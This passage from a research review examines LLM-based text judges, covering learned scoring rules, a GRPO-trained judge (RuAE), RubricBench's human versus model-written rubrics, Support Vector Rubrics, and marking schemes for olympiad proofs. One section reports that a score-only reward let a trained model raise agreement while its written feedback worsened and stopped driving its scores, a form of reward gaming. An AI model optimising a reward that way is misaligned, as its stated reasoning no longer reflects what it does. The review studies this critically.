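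On all four tasks, the rules improved results over the plain prompt more for DeepSeek-V2.5, the model used in the search, than for either Qwen model. A larger model may be better at following rules, or the rules may suit DeepSeek-V2.5 because the search fitted them to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't test the rules on another large model or run a search with either Qwen model.

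DeepSeek-V2.5's τ on essays rose from 0.124 to 0.323, which less harsh grading alone doesn't explain, because a uniform shift in scores doesn't change τ. With the two Qwen models, τ rose by less than 0.03, which could be chance. The sampling error of a single τ on 1,200 essays is about 0.02, although testing both prompts on the same essays cancels some of that error. Meng and Mao report no repeated runs or error bars for the table.

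**Summaries.** Learned rules did better than either of the other two prompts at every model size here. However, DeepSeek-V2.5's apparent jump from 0.009 with the plain prompt to 0.586 is not a credible measure of what rules add. The 7B model reached 0.401 with the plain prompt, and GPT-4 averaged 0.479 with a similarly bare prompt in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a correlation near zero from a 236-billion-parameter model looks more like a fault in the prompt or in the program that reads the answers. The gain over self-written criteria is a more reasonable estimate. It was 0.093 for DeepSeek-V2.5, 0.031 for the 32B model and 0.058 for the 7B model.

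**Reviews.** Learned rules made almost no difference to the two Qwen models on Amazon reviews. The models were off by about 1.2 stars on average with the plain prompt, and by 1.20 and 1.12 with learned rules. A program that always answered "three stars" would also be off by 1.2 on a collection with equal numbers of each rating, such as Keung and colleagues'. Meng and Mao don't report the mix of ratings in their sample, so the comparison is rough, but the models clearly had a lot of room for improvement. This counts against Meng and Mao's suggestion that the rules made little difference because smaller models like these can handle short texts well without advanced reasoning.

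Other systems did better. QwQ, which has as many parameters as the 32B model, was off by only 0.215 stars. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that outputs a rating with no written reasoning, was off by 0.226. Keung and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model on their own reviews and got an average error of 0.53 stars from the English text alone, or 0.43 with the review's title and product category. The task may well be easy, as Meng and Mao say, but that can't explain why rules failed to help models that were doing it badly. More likely, the learned rules do little more than restate what the star ratings mean. DeepSeek-V2.5's error did fall from 1.18 to 0.21, but most of that drop came from writing any criteria at all, which brought the error down to 0.31.

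**Paper recommendations.** Meng and Mao highlight that Chain-of-Rule prompting with DeepSeek-V2.5 beat DeepSeek-R1 by 52% on mAP, but its lead on nDCG was only 3%. They give no chance level, so it is hard to tell how good any of these rankings are. Relish's candidate lists contain on average 19 relevant papers, 21 somewhat relevant ones and about 20 irrelevant ones. Ordering such a list at random would give an nDCG of about 0.8, close to most of the prompted judges' results. If only the relevant papers count as correct, it would also give an mAP of about 0.36, higher than any mAP in the table. Meng and Mao may have used lists with fewer relevant papers or a different version of the measure. Otherwise, the prompted judges ranked papers little better than chance.

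### Did complex tasks benefit most?

Kappa and stars are different units, so the raw gains can't show which task benefited most. A rough alternative is to calculate the share of the gap to a perfect score that the rules closed. On essays, DeepSeek-V2.5 rose from 0.086 to 0.298, which is 0.212 out of a possible 0.914, or 23%. The table gives this share for each task, first relative to the plain prompt and then relative to self-written criteria.

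| Model | Essays (QWK) | Papers (mAP) | Reviews (MAE) | Summaries (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 23%, 26% | 12%, 9% | 82%, 33% | 58%, 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4%, 10% | 4%, 4% | 7%, 0% | 12%, 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4%, 22% | 0%, 0% | 1%, −2% | 9%, 10% |

Compared with the plain prompt, learned rules improved reviews most for DeepSeek-V2.5 and summaries most for both Qwen models. Meng and Mao treat essay scoring and literature search as the complex tasks, but neither improved most for any model. The comparison with self-written criteria supports their claim better, because essay scoring improved most for both Qwen models, partly because self-written criteria had made it worse. Gains on paper recommendations are near the bottom in both comparisons.

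This way of counting also has problems, because a perfect score is out of reach on most of these tasks and the distance to it means something different for each measure. The main problem, though, is that the datasets differ in many ways besides complexity, and no choice of measure would fix that. A better test would use the same kind of text throughout and vary how many aspects a judge has to weigh.

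Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) come closer to holding the kind of text fixed in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*. They learned rubrics for two sets of student essays, one from an ASAP assignment that Meng and Mao also used and the other, TOEFL11, by learners of English. Their method is simpler than tree search. A model scores ten essays and explains each score, then reads its explanations beside the human scores and rewrites the rubric. If the new rubric agrees better with the human scores on 100 other essays, it replaces the old one. After ten rounds, they test the best rubric on unseen essays.

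On ASAP, a one-sentence rubric that only named the scale gave a kappa of 0.17. After refinement it gave 0.48, compared with 0.26 for the official rubric. On TOEFL11, refinement raised kappa from 0.57 to 0.64 when it started from the one-sentence rubric, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.56 when it started from the official one. Refined rubrics beat the official rubric for four of five models on ASAP but only two on TOEFL11. Both tasks involve judging essays as a whole, so complexity is unlikely to explain the difference. Agreement on TOEFL11 was already fairly high, partly because its scores have only three levels, so there were fewer errors to learn from.

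Harada and colleagues also refined the rubric separately for each model, so their results are good evidence that learning can help on essays when the same model finds and applies the rubric. The results aren't evidence that tree search is the best way to learn, or that a large gain requires a learned rubric. *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) describes an earlier method by Lee and colleagues that splits a rubric into separate traits, with no graded examples in the prompt. That method beat a plain prompt by up to 0.35 in kappa, more than the learned rules added for DeepSeek-V2.5.

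### Training a judge on pairs of texts

A judge can still misapply a good rule given in its prompt. To address this, Meng and Mao trained Qwen2.5-7B to produce scores closer to human scores, and called the trained model RuAE.

Each training prompt contains two texts and a list of sub-rules. The list combines the sub-rules from the best learned rules and, where two versions of an aspect overlap, includes only the one with the higher reward. RuAE chooses the aspects it judges important, weights them, analyses both texts and scores them. It can give evidence more weight than word choice, whereas the search that found the rules weighted all aspects equally.

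The reward uses the pairwise formula that Meng and Mao also tried in the search. The order reward is 1 if the model puts the two texts in the same order as people did and −1 if not, and a tie counts as correct only if people also tied them. The absolute reward is the sum of 1 − 2|s − s*| / range over the two texts. The total ranges from −3 to 3, where 3 is a perfect answer.

Suppose people gave one essay a 4 and another a 3 on the six-point scale, which has a range of 5. The model tries four times.

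| Model's scores (human: 4, 3) | Order reward | Absolute reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3.0 |
| 3, 2 | 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4, 4 | −1 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3, 4 | −1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.2 |

Scoring both essays one point too low earns a much higher reward than scoring one exactly right but giving the other the same score, because a tie loses the reward for ranking the essays in the correct order.

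When people gave both essays the same score, the order reward can make the formula favour the less accurate answer. If both human scores are 4, a model that answers 4 and 3 gets 0.6, while a model that answers 2 and 2 gets 1.4, even though it is two points off on each essay. Ties are common on a six-point scale, so this will sometimes happen unless the training pairs exclude them.

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

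advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the mean reward is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.14, so the four advantages are about 1.31, 0.61, −0.79 and −1.14. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on another judge trained this way, explains that using the group average as a baseline removes the need for a second model to predict how good each answer should be. However, *RePO* (2025) points out that if every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can happen when a pair of texts is so easy that the model always scores it correctly.

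### What training added

The next table compares RuAE with other judges that Meng and Mao tested. The last two rows show older models, which vary by task: BERT and RoBERTa for essays and reviews, SciBERT and SPECTER for papers, and UniEval and BARTScore for summaries.

| Judge | Essays, QWK | Essays, τ | Papers, mAP | Papers, nDCG | Reviews, MAE | Summaries, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chain-of-Rule | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.293 | 0.826 | 1.20 | 0.456 |
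| RuAE (7B) | 0.379 | 0.326 | 0.301 | 0.934 | 0.366 | 0.466 |
| Qwen-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.017 | 0.089 | 0.234 | 0.874 | 1.93 | 0.168 |
| BERT, SciBERT or UniEval | 0.017 | −0.027 | 0.109 | 0.853 | 1.22 | 0.364 |
| RoBERTa, SPECTER or BARTScore | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.241 | 0.876 | 0.226 | 0.435 |

RuAE has the highest kappa on essays of any judge in the study, 0.379 compared with 0.315 for DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times larger. On paper recommendations, RuAE has the best nDCG, but Chain-of-Rule prompting with DeepSeek-V2.5 has the best mAP, 0.320 compared with 0.301 for RuAE. RoBERTa, QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V2.5 all beat RuAE on reviews, and both larger models with learned rules beat it on summaries.

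On the essays, training brought RuAE's scores closer to the human scale but didn't make it better at ranking the essays. Compared with Chain-of-Rule prompting on the same base model, kappa rose from 0.316 to 0.379, but τ barely moved, from 0.325 to 0.326. Meng and Mao's plots of the predicted scores are consistent with this. Plain scoring mostly gave 2s and 3s, although 4 was more common among the human scores. Chain-of-Rule prompting gave too many 3s and 4s, and RuAE's scores matched the human distribution most closely. A closer match to the scale helps a school that needs a mark for each essay, but not someone who only wants to know which of two essays is better.

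Training helped most clearly on reviews, where the average error fell by 70%, from 1.20 stars to 0.37. Meng and Mao consider this the task with low reasoning demands. So neither training nor prompting consistently produced the largest gains on the complex tasks.

### Why supervised fine-tuning failed

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model directly on texts and their correct scores, with no trial and error. Meng and Mao chose reinforcement learning instead, partly because they expected supervised fine-tuning to overfit. When they fine-tuned Qwen-7B this way, its essay scores had almost no relation to the human ones. On reviews, its error was 1.93 stars, close to the 2.0 that always answering "five stars" would produce on a balanced set.

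Other studies show that this failure is not typical. *Beyond Score Prediction* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on ASAP and got kappas of 0.824 and 0.702 on the two assignments that Meng and Mao used. Training the same model by reinforcement learning (GRPO), with a reward for accurate scores, did slightly better, with kappas of 0.840 and 0.739. Averaged over all eight assignments, fine-tuning reached 0.784 and reinforcement learning 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a single human rater.

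Meng and Mao had enough essays for fine-tuning, with 2,382 in their training set. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes work by Wang and Gayed, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a dataset of 480 essays by learners of English and reached a kappa of 0.78. Fine-tuning may lose its advantage when human scores are very scarce. *HypoEval*, which learns criteria from 30 human evaluations, beat a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model by about 12% on average, even though the fine-tuned model had at least three times as many evaluations.

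BERT and RoBERTa also had kappas near zero on Meng and Mao's essays, whereas a BERT-based scorer in *Beyond Score Prediction* reached 0.833 and 0.730 on the same two assignments. Since all three trained models failed on this dataset, the most likely cause is a fault in how Meng and Mao prepared the data or trained the models. The score scale may be part of the problem, since official scores for the first assignment run from 2 to 12 and Meng and Mao describe all their essays as scored from 1 to 6. Whatever the cause, the weak baselines make RuAE look better than it is. Its kappa of 0.379 is about half of what ordinary fine-tuning achieves on these essays. The two studies use different scales and splits, but switching from averaged to summed marks changed kappa by less than 0.03 in Doewes and colleagues' test, so the scale is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

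### Do the rules explain RuAE's results?

Meng and Mao ran three ablations, each removing or replacing one part of the method to see how much it matters. All three made results worse overall.

Removing the order reward noticeably lowered kappa on essays but had little effect on reviews. Meng and Mao conclude that the order reward helps the judge learn how essays compare with each other. Kappa also depends on how close the scores are, so the ablation doesn't show directly that the reward improved the order.

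Replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on high-reward examples from the search caused the largest drop. Meng and Mao found that these examples were mostly texts that were easy to score. Some also had a correct overall score but wrong scores for individual aspects, so the model was learning from faulty analysis.

The last ablation skipped training and used Chain-of-Rule prompting alone. Results held up fairly well on essays and summaries but fell on reviews and paper recommendations.

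These experiments don't include the most important comparison for written criteria, the same reinforcement learning with no learned rules in the prompt, so they can't show whether RuAE does well because of the rules or because training taught it what scores people give. *Beyond Score Prediction* gives some reason to think the training is responsible, because its models came close to human agreement with the official scoring guidelines in their prompts and no learned rules.

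The reward is another reason for doubt. Meng and Mao say they designed it to make the model follow the rules while giving reasonable scores, but both parts of the formula depend only on the scores. A model can earn the full reward with an analysis that doesn't follow the rules. Similarly, when the reward in *Beyond Score Prediction* covered only scores, the model's kappa rose from 0.334 to 0.804, while the quality of its written feedback, judged against the study's rubric, fell from 0.698 to 0.561. Leaving the feedback out of both training and testing lowered kappa by less than 0.001, so the model had learned to score essays without relying on what it wrote about them. Adding a reward for good feedback raised feedback quality to 0.840 with no loss of accuracy, so a judge can learn to do both when the reward covers both.

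### Newer models and other standards

Prompted models still have trouble with these essays, even though much stronger models have replaced all the ones in Meng and Mao's experiments. *Beyond Score Prediction*, published in July 2026, tested two models with no special prompting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.165 on the first of the two assignments and 0.519 on the second, and Qwen3.7-Max had 0.231 and 0.517. Both tended to score too low. Adding a question that asked why the essay should not get the next lower score raised DeepSeek's average kappa over all eight assignments from 0.430 to 0.471 and Qwen's from 0.446 to 0.506. The question contains no criteria, so part of the apparent benefit of a better rubric may come from making a harsh judge more generous, which other changes to the prompt can also do. GPT-5.5, with the scoring guidelines in its prompt, averaged 0.56.

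The original ASAP essays may have become too easy to be a useful test of trained models. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) describes the dataset as possibly saturated and uses an updated version instead. Future tests of learned rules would need harder essays as well as newer judges.

They would also need tasks where competent people apply different standards. Two of Meng and Mao's datasets may contain such differences. Each Amazon rating comes from the person who wrote the review, and one reviewer's four stars may be another's five. Most Relish labels come from a paper's own author, whose idea of a relevant paper may be unusual. But with a single target score for each item, a difference in standards looks the same as a judge's mistake. To tell them apart, researchers would need several people's scores for the same texts, and would have to check whether a learned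 rule brings the judge's scores closer to everyone's or only to some people's.

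## Criteria written by people and criteria written by models

Learned scoring rules need texts that people have already graded. Where none exist, someone has to write the criteria from scratch, and the easiest option is to have the judge write its own. In Meng and Mao's experiments, models that wrote their own criteria often graded essays worse than models given no guidance. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this shortcut on judges comparing answers to chatbot requests. They gave the same judges no rubric, a rubric the judge had written, or a rubric written by people.

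### The RubricBench comparison

The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which is better. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing collections and kept those that were difficult in at least one of three ways: the request combined several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone; or judge models made two or more reasoning errors when they compared the answers.

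Two annotators then separately drafted a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping the criteria the annotators agreed on and deleting any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. A rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no items, usually 4 to 6, and covers what the request implies as well as what it states. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither.

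The table shows how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred, in percent.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

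Judges did 22 to 28 percentage points better with rubrics written by people than with rubrics they wrote themselves. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much better with a human rubric than Gemini-3-Pro did with its own. Self-written rubrics added 19 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but less than 7 for every other judge.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the benefit of human rubrics but not that of self-written ones. On the same pairs, GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with human rubrics, close to the 84.7% above. The study's five judges averaged 57.4% with no rubric and 57.3% with rubrics they wrote themselves. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% with no rubric in this study but 40.2% in the table, so differences in set-up can matter more than whether the judge writes a rubric.

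### Results by type of request

Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy for each type of request. These are the figures for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Type of request | Share of pairs | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 36.5% | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 |
| Coding | 23.9% | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 |
| Science and maths | 23.8% | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
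| Safety | 7.0% | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 |

Replacing the judge's own rubric with a human-written one helped least on instruction following, where requests tend to state their requirements and a model can copy them into a rubric. It helped most on safety, where the right answer is often a refusal but nothing in the request indicates that. In one example, a user asks for a graphic story about a real celebrity's body. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the model's rubric checks that the story includes all the details the user wanted, so a refusal fails.

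The safety figures come from only about 80 pairs and depend on how the prompt asks for a rubric. Gemini-3-Flash's own rubrics gave 25% on safety with Zhang and colleagues' prompt and 50%, still no better than guessing, with Sun and colleagues' prompt. Human rubrics gave more than 90% in both studies.

### What model-written criteria get wrong

Another request is for generic Java code that converts any SQL database query into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database. Zhang and colleagues treat this as impossible. The human-written rubric requires an answer to admit that covering every case is unrealistic, say which queries it supports, and implement those.

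The model-written rubric misses this unstated requirement and treats "all cases" as achievable. It also includes an irrelevant item, which requires a particular parsing library that the user never mentioned. The rubric is too rigid as well, because it requires one programming pattern where others would work. An answer that explains the limits and covers a subset of queries wins under the human rubric but fails as incomplete under the model-written one, where a partial converter presented as handling everything wins.

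To see how common these faults are, Zhang and colleagues compared model-written and human rubrics item by item. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best of them, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these items hallucinations, which is too strong a term. An item counted as a match only if it tested the same thing at the same level of detail, so the unmatched items include sensible ones that the annotators left out or worded differently.

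Most model-written criteria seem reasonable. When Claude 4.5 Haiku rated individual criteria, it gave the lowest score for necessity to 18% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. It gave the highest score for rigidity to 13% and 8%, respectively. These differences look too small to explain a 26-point gap in accuracy, so missing criteria probably lower accuracy more than superfluous ones do.

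Rubrics written by newer models still leave out much of what experts look for. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, used 105 questions from HealthBench, each with a rubric written by physicians. They had GPT-5.6-Terra answer the questions, then edit each answer to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. If the model's rubric were a good substitute for the physicians' rubric, the edited answers should also have met more of the physicians' criteria. Rubrics by Opus-5 produced a net gain of 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. The gain from rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was indistinguishable from zero.

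Rewriting answers to fail the model-written criteria had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6-Terra did this to its answers, they stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Model-written rubrics can therefore help detect when a good answer has got worse, but they are poor at identifying what it still lacks.

### Sampling and revising more rubrics

A model that overlooks a requirement once might notice it on another attempt, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether more computation would help. Sampling 32 rubrics per request instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini-3-Flash's at about 57%. Repeated revision didn't help much either, with Gemini-3-Flash going from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with eight.

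Models revise rubrics better when they can use evidence of how a draft scores real answers. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for each task and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 then added criteria for flaws the draft had missed, and a program removed criteria that the weak model met more often than the strong one. On four benchmarks, the average rank correlation between the generated and expert rubrics on a separate set of answers rose from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.428 after two rounds of revision.

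That improvement leaves most of the gap open. On RubricBench, the revised rubrics led to the right answer 59.8% of the time, and five other configurations scored between 52.4% and 59.3%, even though these figures leave out pairs with nearly equal scores. Specialized training gives similar results. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write rubrics. On 700 questions, its rankings of answers correlated at 0.46 with those from expert rubrics, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.2 without special training.

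Imperfect rubrics can still help train a weaker model. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to meet their generated criteria, and its score under the physicians' criteria rose by 20.5% on new HealthBench questions. They still recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. Agreement between judges cannot replace this review. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

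### Errors that remain with a human rubric

Even with human-written rubrics, the judges in RubricBench picked the wrong answer at least 15% of the time. To find out how much of this error was due to the judges, Zhang and colleagues had two people and a Gemini model judge the same 100 pairs with each kind of rubric.

| Who judged | With human rubrics | With Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
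| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Accuracy varied by about 30 points with the source of the rubric and by 7 to 9 points with the choice of judge. On a sample of 100 pairs, the difference between judges could partly be chance, but the difference between rubrics is too large for that. The experiment didn't test people without a rubric, so it can't show how much the human rubric contributed to their 92% accuracy or how much the Gemini-written one lowered it.

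Zhang and colleagues describe several ways in which judges go wrong with a human-written rubric. The clearest is treating a binding requirement as optional. In one example, a programmer wants planets in a game to be spaced further apart, and the rubric requires a complete function that can replace the old one. One answer provides the function, while the other supplies only a patch. The judge notes that the patch fails the requirement but prefers that answer anyway because its explanation is better.

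In other cases, the rubric doesn't settle which answer is better. One rubric requires a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional league. The first answer is a screenplay with a fictional player. The second names a real quarterback but places him in college football and isn't a screenplay. The judge counts the items each answer meets and picks the screenplay. Zhang and colleagues consider this an error because both requirements were binding, but the rubric gives no rule for choosing between two answers that fail. In another pair, about how much water to drink, both answers meet every item, so the judge decides by a standard of its own.

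The request for the SQL converter appears again among the judges' errors. This time, the judges wrongly chose an answer that compiles but has only comments where the conversion code should be. In the earlier account, the answer with the same label had working code and was the right choice. Either the benchmark contains two pairs for this request or one of the descriptions is wrong.

### How the design affects the result

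Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which appearances mislead, so judges without a rubric do badly. This explains how DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8%, well below chance. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three more general benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. It averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with a rubric it wrote itself. Making a judge write and follow its own criteria can therefore worsen its judgments when it is already doing well.

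The selection probably widens the gap between human and model-written rubrics too. One reason for including a pair was unstated requirements, which people add to a rubric and models tend to miss. The human rubrics also took more work. Two annotators and a reviewer produced each one, and the team tested some of them on sample answers from other models. A single expert working quickly might do less well. For example, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark list many facts that the question doesn't ask for.

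RubricBench measures the value of criteria that competent people already agree on. Each pair has one correct answer, and the reviewers removed subjective criteria and kept only those with a consensus. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no items may not capture quality in highly subjective tasks such as creative writing. The gain of 22 to 28 points therefore applies to tasks with a shared standard, and is little evidence about tasks on which competent people would write different rubrics.

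### Specific and general criteria

Every rubric in RubricBench applies to one request, which makes a large set expensive to write. A general rubric costs much less because it can serve a whole dataset. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared four levels of detail on HealthBench questions:

- no rubric
- 5 general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
- 37 more detailed criteria, each shared by many questions
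- criteria that physicians wrote for the particular question

Several Qwen models compared a physician's answer with a deliberately bad one. They picked the physician's answer most reliably when given the question-specific criteria, and the 37 shared criteria also worked better than no rubric. Coarser criteria led to many ties because both answers met them.

Dhole and Agichtein produced the bad answers by having a model answer each question while following criteria meant for unrelated questions. This favours specific criteria, because the resulting answer can be clear and accurate without addressing what was asked, and a general rubric is unlikely to detect that. The physicians' answers were also not reliably good. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test, the physician's answer scored higher under the physicians' own criteria only about 60% of the time. The advantage of specific criteria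 is plausible and fits the RubricBench results, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

Dhole and Agichtein also tested whether a model could write the specific criteria itself. In one question, someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards advice on heavy bleeding after the birth and penalizes manoeuvres that people in labour can't perform on themselves. Qwen3-14B's rubric covers urgency and transfer to a hospital but misses many such details.

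RubricRAG finds similar questions that already have physician-written rubrics and puts those rubrics in the model's prompt as examples. When Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics without examples, scores under them had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores under the physicians' rubrics. The correlation was 0.47 with examples from 20 random questions and 0.55 with examples from 20 similar questions. Human criteria can thus be useful beyond the question they were written for. However, RubricRAG's rubrics contained more near-duplicate items.

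### Learning criteria that separate close answers

RubricRAG still needs a stock of human rubrics. Support Vector Rubrics (SVR) needs only pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Sun and colleagues, who propose SVR, argue that models write weak rubrics because they describe good answers in general, with criteria such as clarity that two close answers may both meet. SVR instead shows a model both answers and asks for criteria that only the better one meets. These go into a bank of about 1,000 criteria. Auto-Rubric also extracts criteria from preferences, but SVR learns which ones to use for each request and how much weight to give each.

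For a request x and two answers a and b, the judge's verdict depends on the margin

F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

zᵢ is the judge's comparison of the answers on criterion i. It is 1 if only a passes, −1 if only b passes and 0 if they get the same result, plus 0.25 if the judge rates a as better on that criterion or minus 0.25 if it rates b as better. The weight wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to this request, which a small neural network predicts. A positive F means a wins.

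Suppose a request has two relevant criteria, the main requirement and style, with α values of 0.6 and 0.4 and w values of 1.5 and 0.5. Answer a meets the main requirement and b fails it, so z is 1.25. Both pass on style, but b is slightly better, so z is −0.25. The margin is 0.6 × 1.5 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.075. Answer a wins because, with these weights, a slight advantage in style can't outweigh a failure on the main requirement.

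Training adjusts α and w to make the margin positive for the answers people preferred. After each round, the program collects the pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. A model writes plausible but worse answers to the requests in those pairs and proposes further criteria that would expose them. The program then discards criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. The name comes from support vector machines, a classification method in which the hardest cases determine the boundary between classes.

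Sun and colleagues trained SVR on 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, holding out 5% of them. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, against 59.0% with the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones. Safety was the main exception, at 83.8% against 92.5% with human rubrics. Giving the selected criteria equal weights reduced overall accuracy to 64.3%. Asking the model what makes a good response, instead of what separates the two answers, reduced it to 73.5%.

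These results suggest that people's preferences can replace rubrics written by people, but there are reasons for caution. HelpSteer3 is also one of RubricBench's sources, so SVR could have learned the habits of HelpSteer3's raters even though Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text. By their count, SVR selected safety criteria more than 14,000 times on RubricBench, coding criteria 32 times, and science and maths criteria twice. Knowledge of what makes good code can therefore hardly explain its 83.4% accuracy on coding. On the three more general benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, almost the same as the 87.0% for the judge with no rubric.

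SVR's criteria also seem to differ from the human ones. The two kinds of rubric led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, and on those pairs each was right about half the time. Both gave the wrong verdict on 42 pairs, not many more than the 33 expected if their errors were unrelated. In one pair, the user wants a short, polite email. The human rubric rewards completeness and so favours a long reply with topics the user didn't request, whereas SVR favours the short one. In another, the user wants a personal statement polished. SVR favours a tidy list of suggestions, while the human rubric correctly favours the answer that contains the revised text.

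Sun and colleagues examined the 42 pairs that both got wrong. In 19, the judge couldn't apply the criteria reliably, for instance because it would have had to run code. In 5, the human label was probably a mistake. The other 18 were matters of taste, where no criterion a judge could verify would explain why people preferred one answer.

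## Complex reasoning: weighing many aspects or checking an answer

In Meng and Mao's claim about learned rules, "complex analysis" can mean either checking whether an answer is correct or weighing the visible qualities of a text. These tasks pose different problems for a judge. It might have to run code before it could apply a criterion for correctness, while in judging an essay it might not know what to look for.

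### One letter and one proof

Suppose the student's letter about computers makes three claims but supports only one, with a story about a relative abroad. To apply the criterion "specific, relevant support for each main claim," the judge must find the claims and look for support. The letter contains everything the judge needs, and the same criterion works for any other letter.

Now take a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print it with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Halfway through, the solution reaches two equations,

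r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0

and concludes that b and c are both zero. This follows only because r₁ and r₂ are different numbers. If both were 2, then b = 1 and c = −2 would also satisfy the equations.

Suppose a proof draws the conclusion without using the fact that r₁ and r₂ differ. A judge that can't spot this gap will consider the proof valid, so the criterion "the proof must be valid" doesn't help. The marking scheme gives 2 of the 7 points for this step and takes one off if the proof doesn't use r₁ ≠ r₂, so the judge only has to check whether that fact is used.

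### What marking schemes add

Ma and colleagues tested this difference on 435 proofs that language models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Six judges then scored the same proofs with general grading instructions alone, or with a reference solution, a marking scheme for the problem, or both. The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores, in points.

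| Judge | General instructions | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme reduced the error by 36% to 54%, while the reference solution reduced it by only 4% to 21%. With general instructions, every judge scored the proofs too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average, so part of the gain came from stricter scoring. The marking scheme barely improved o3's ranking of the proofs (Kendall's τ rose from 0.435 to 0.477) but greatly improved DeepSeek-R1's (0.102 to 0.450).

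The experts had graded with the same marking schemes, which gives an advantage to judges that receive them. The schemes contain both the steps that matter and the way these graders divide the points. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its scores moved further from the experts'.

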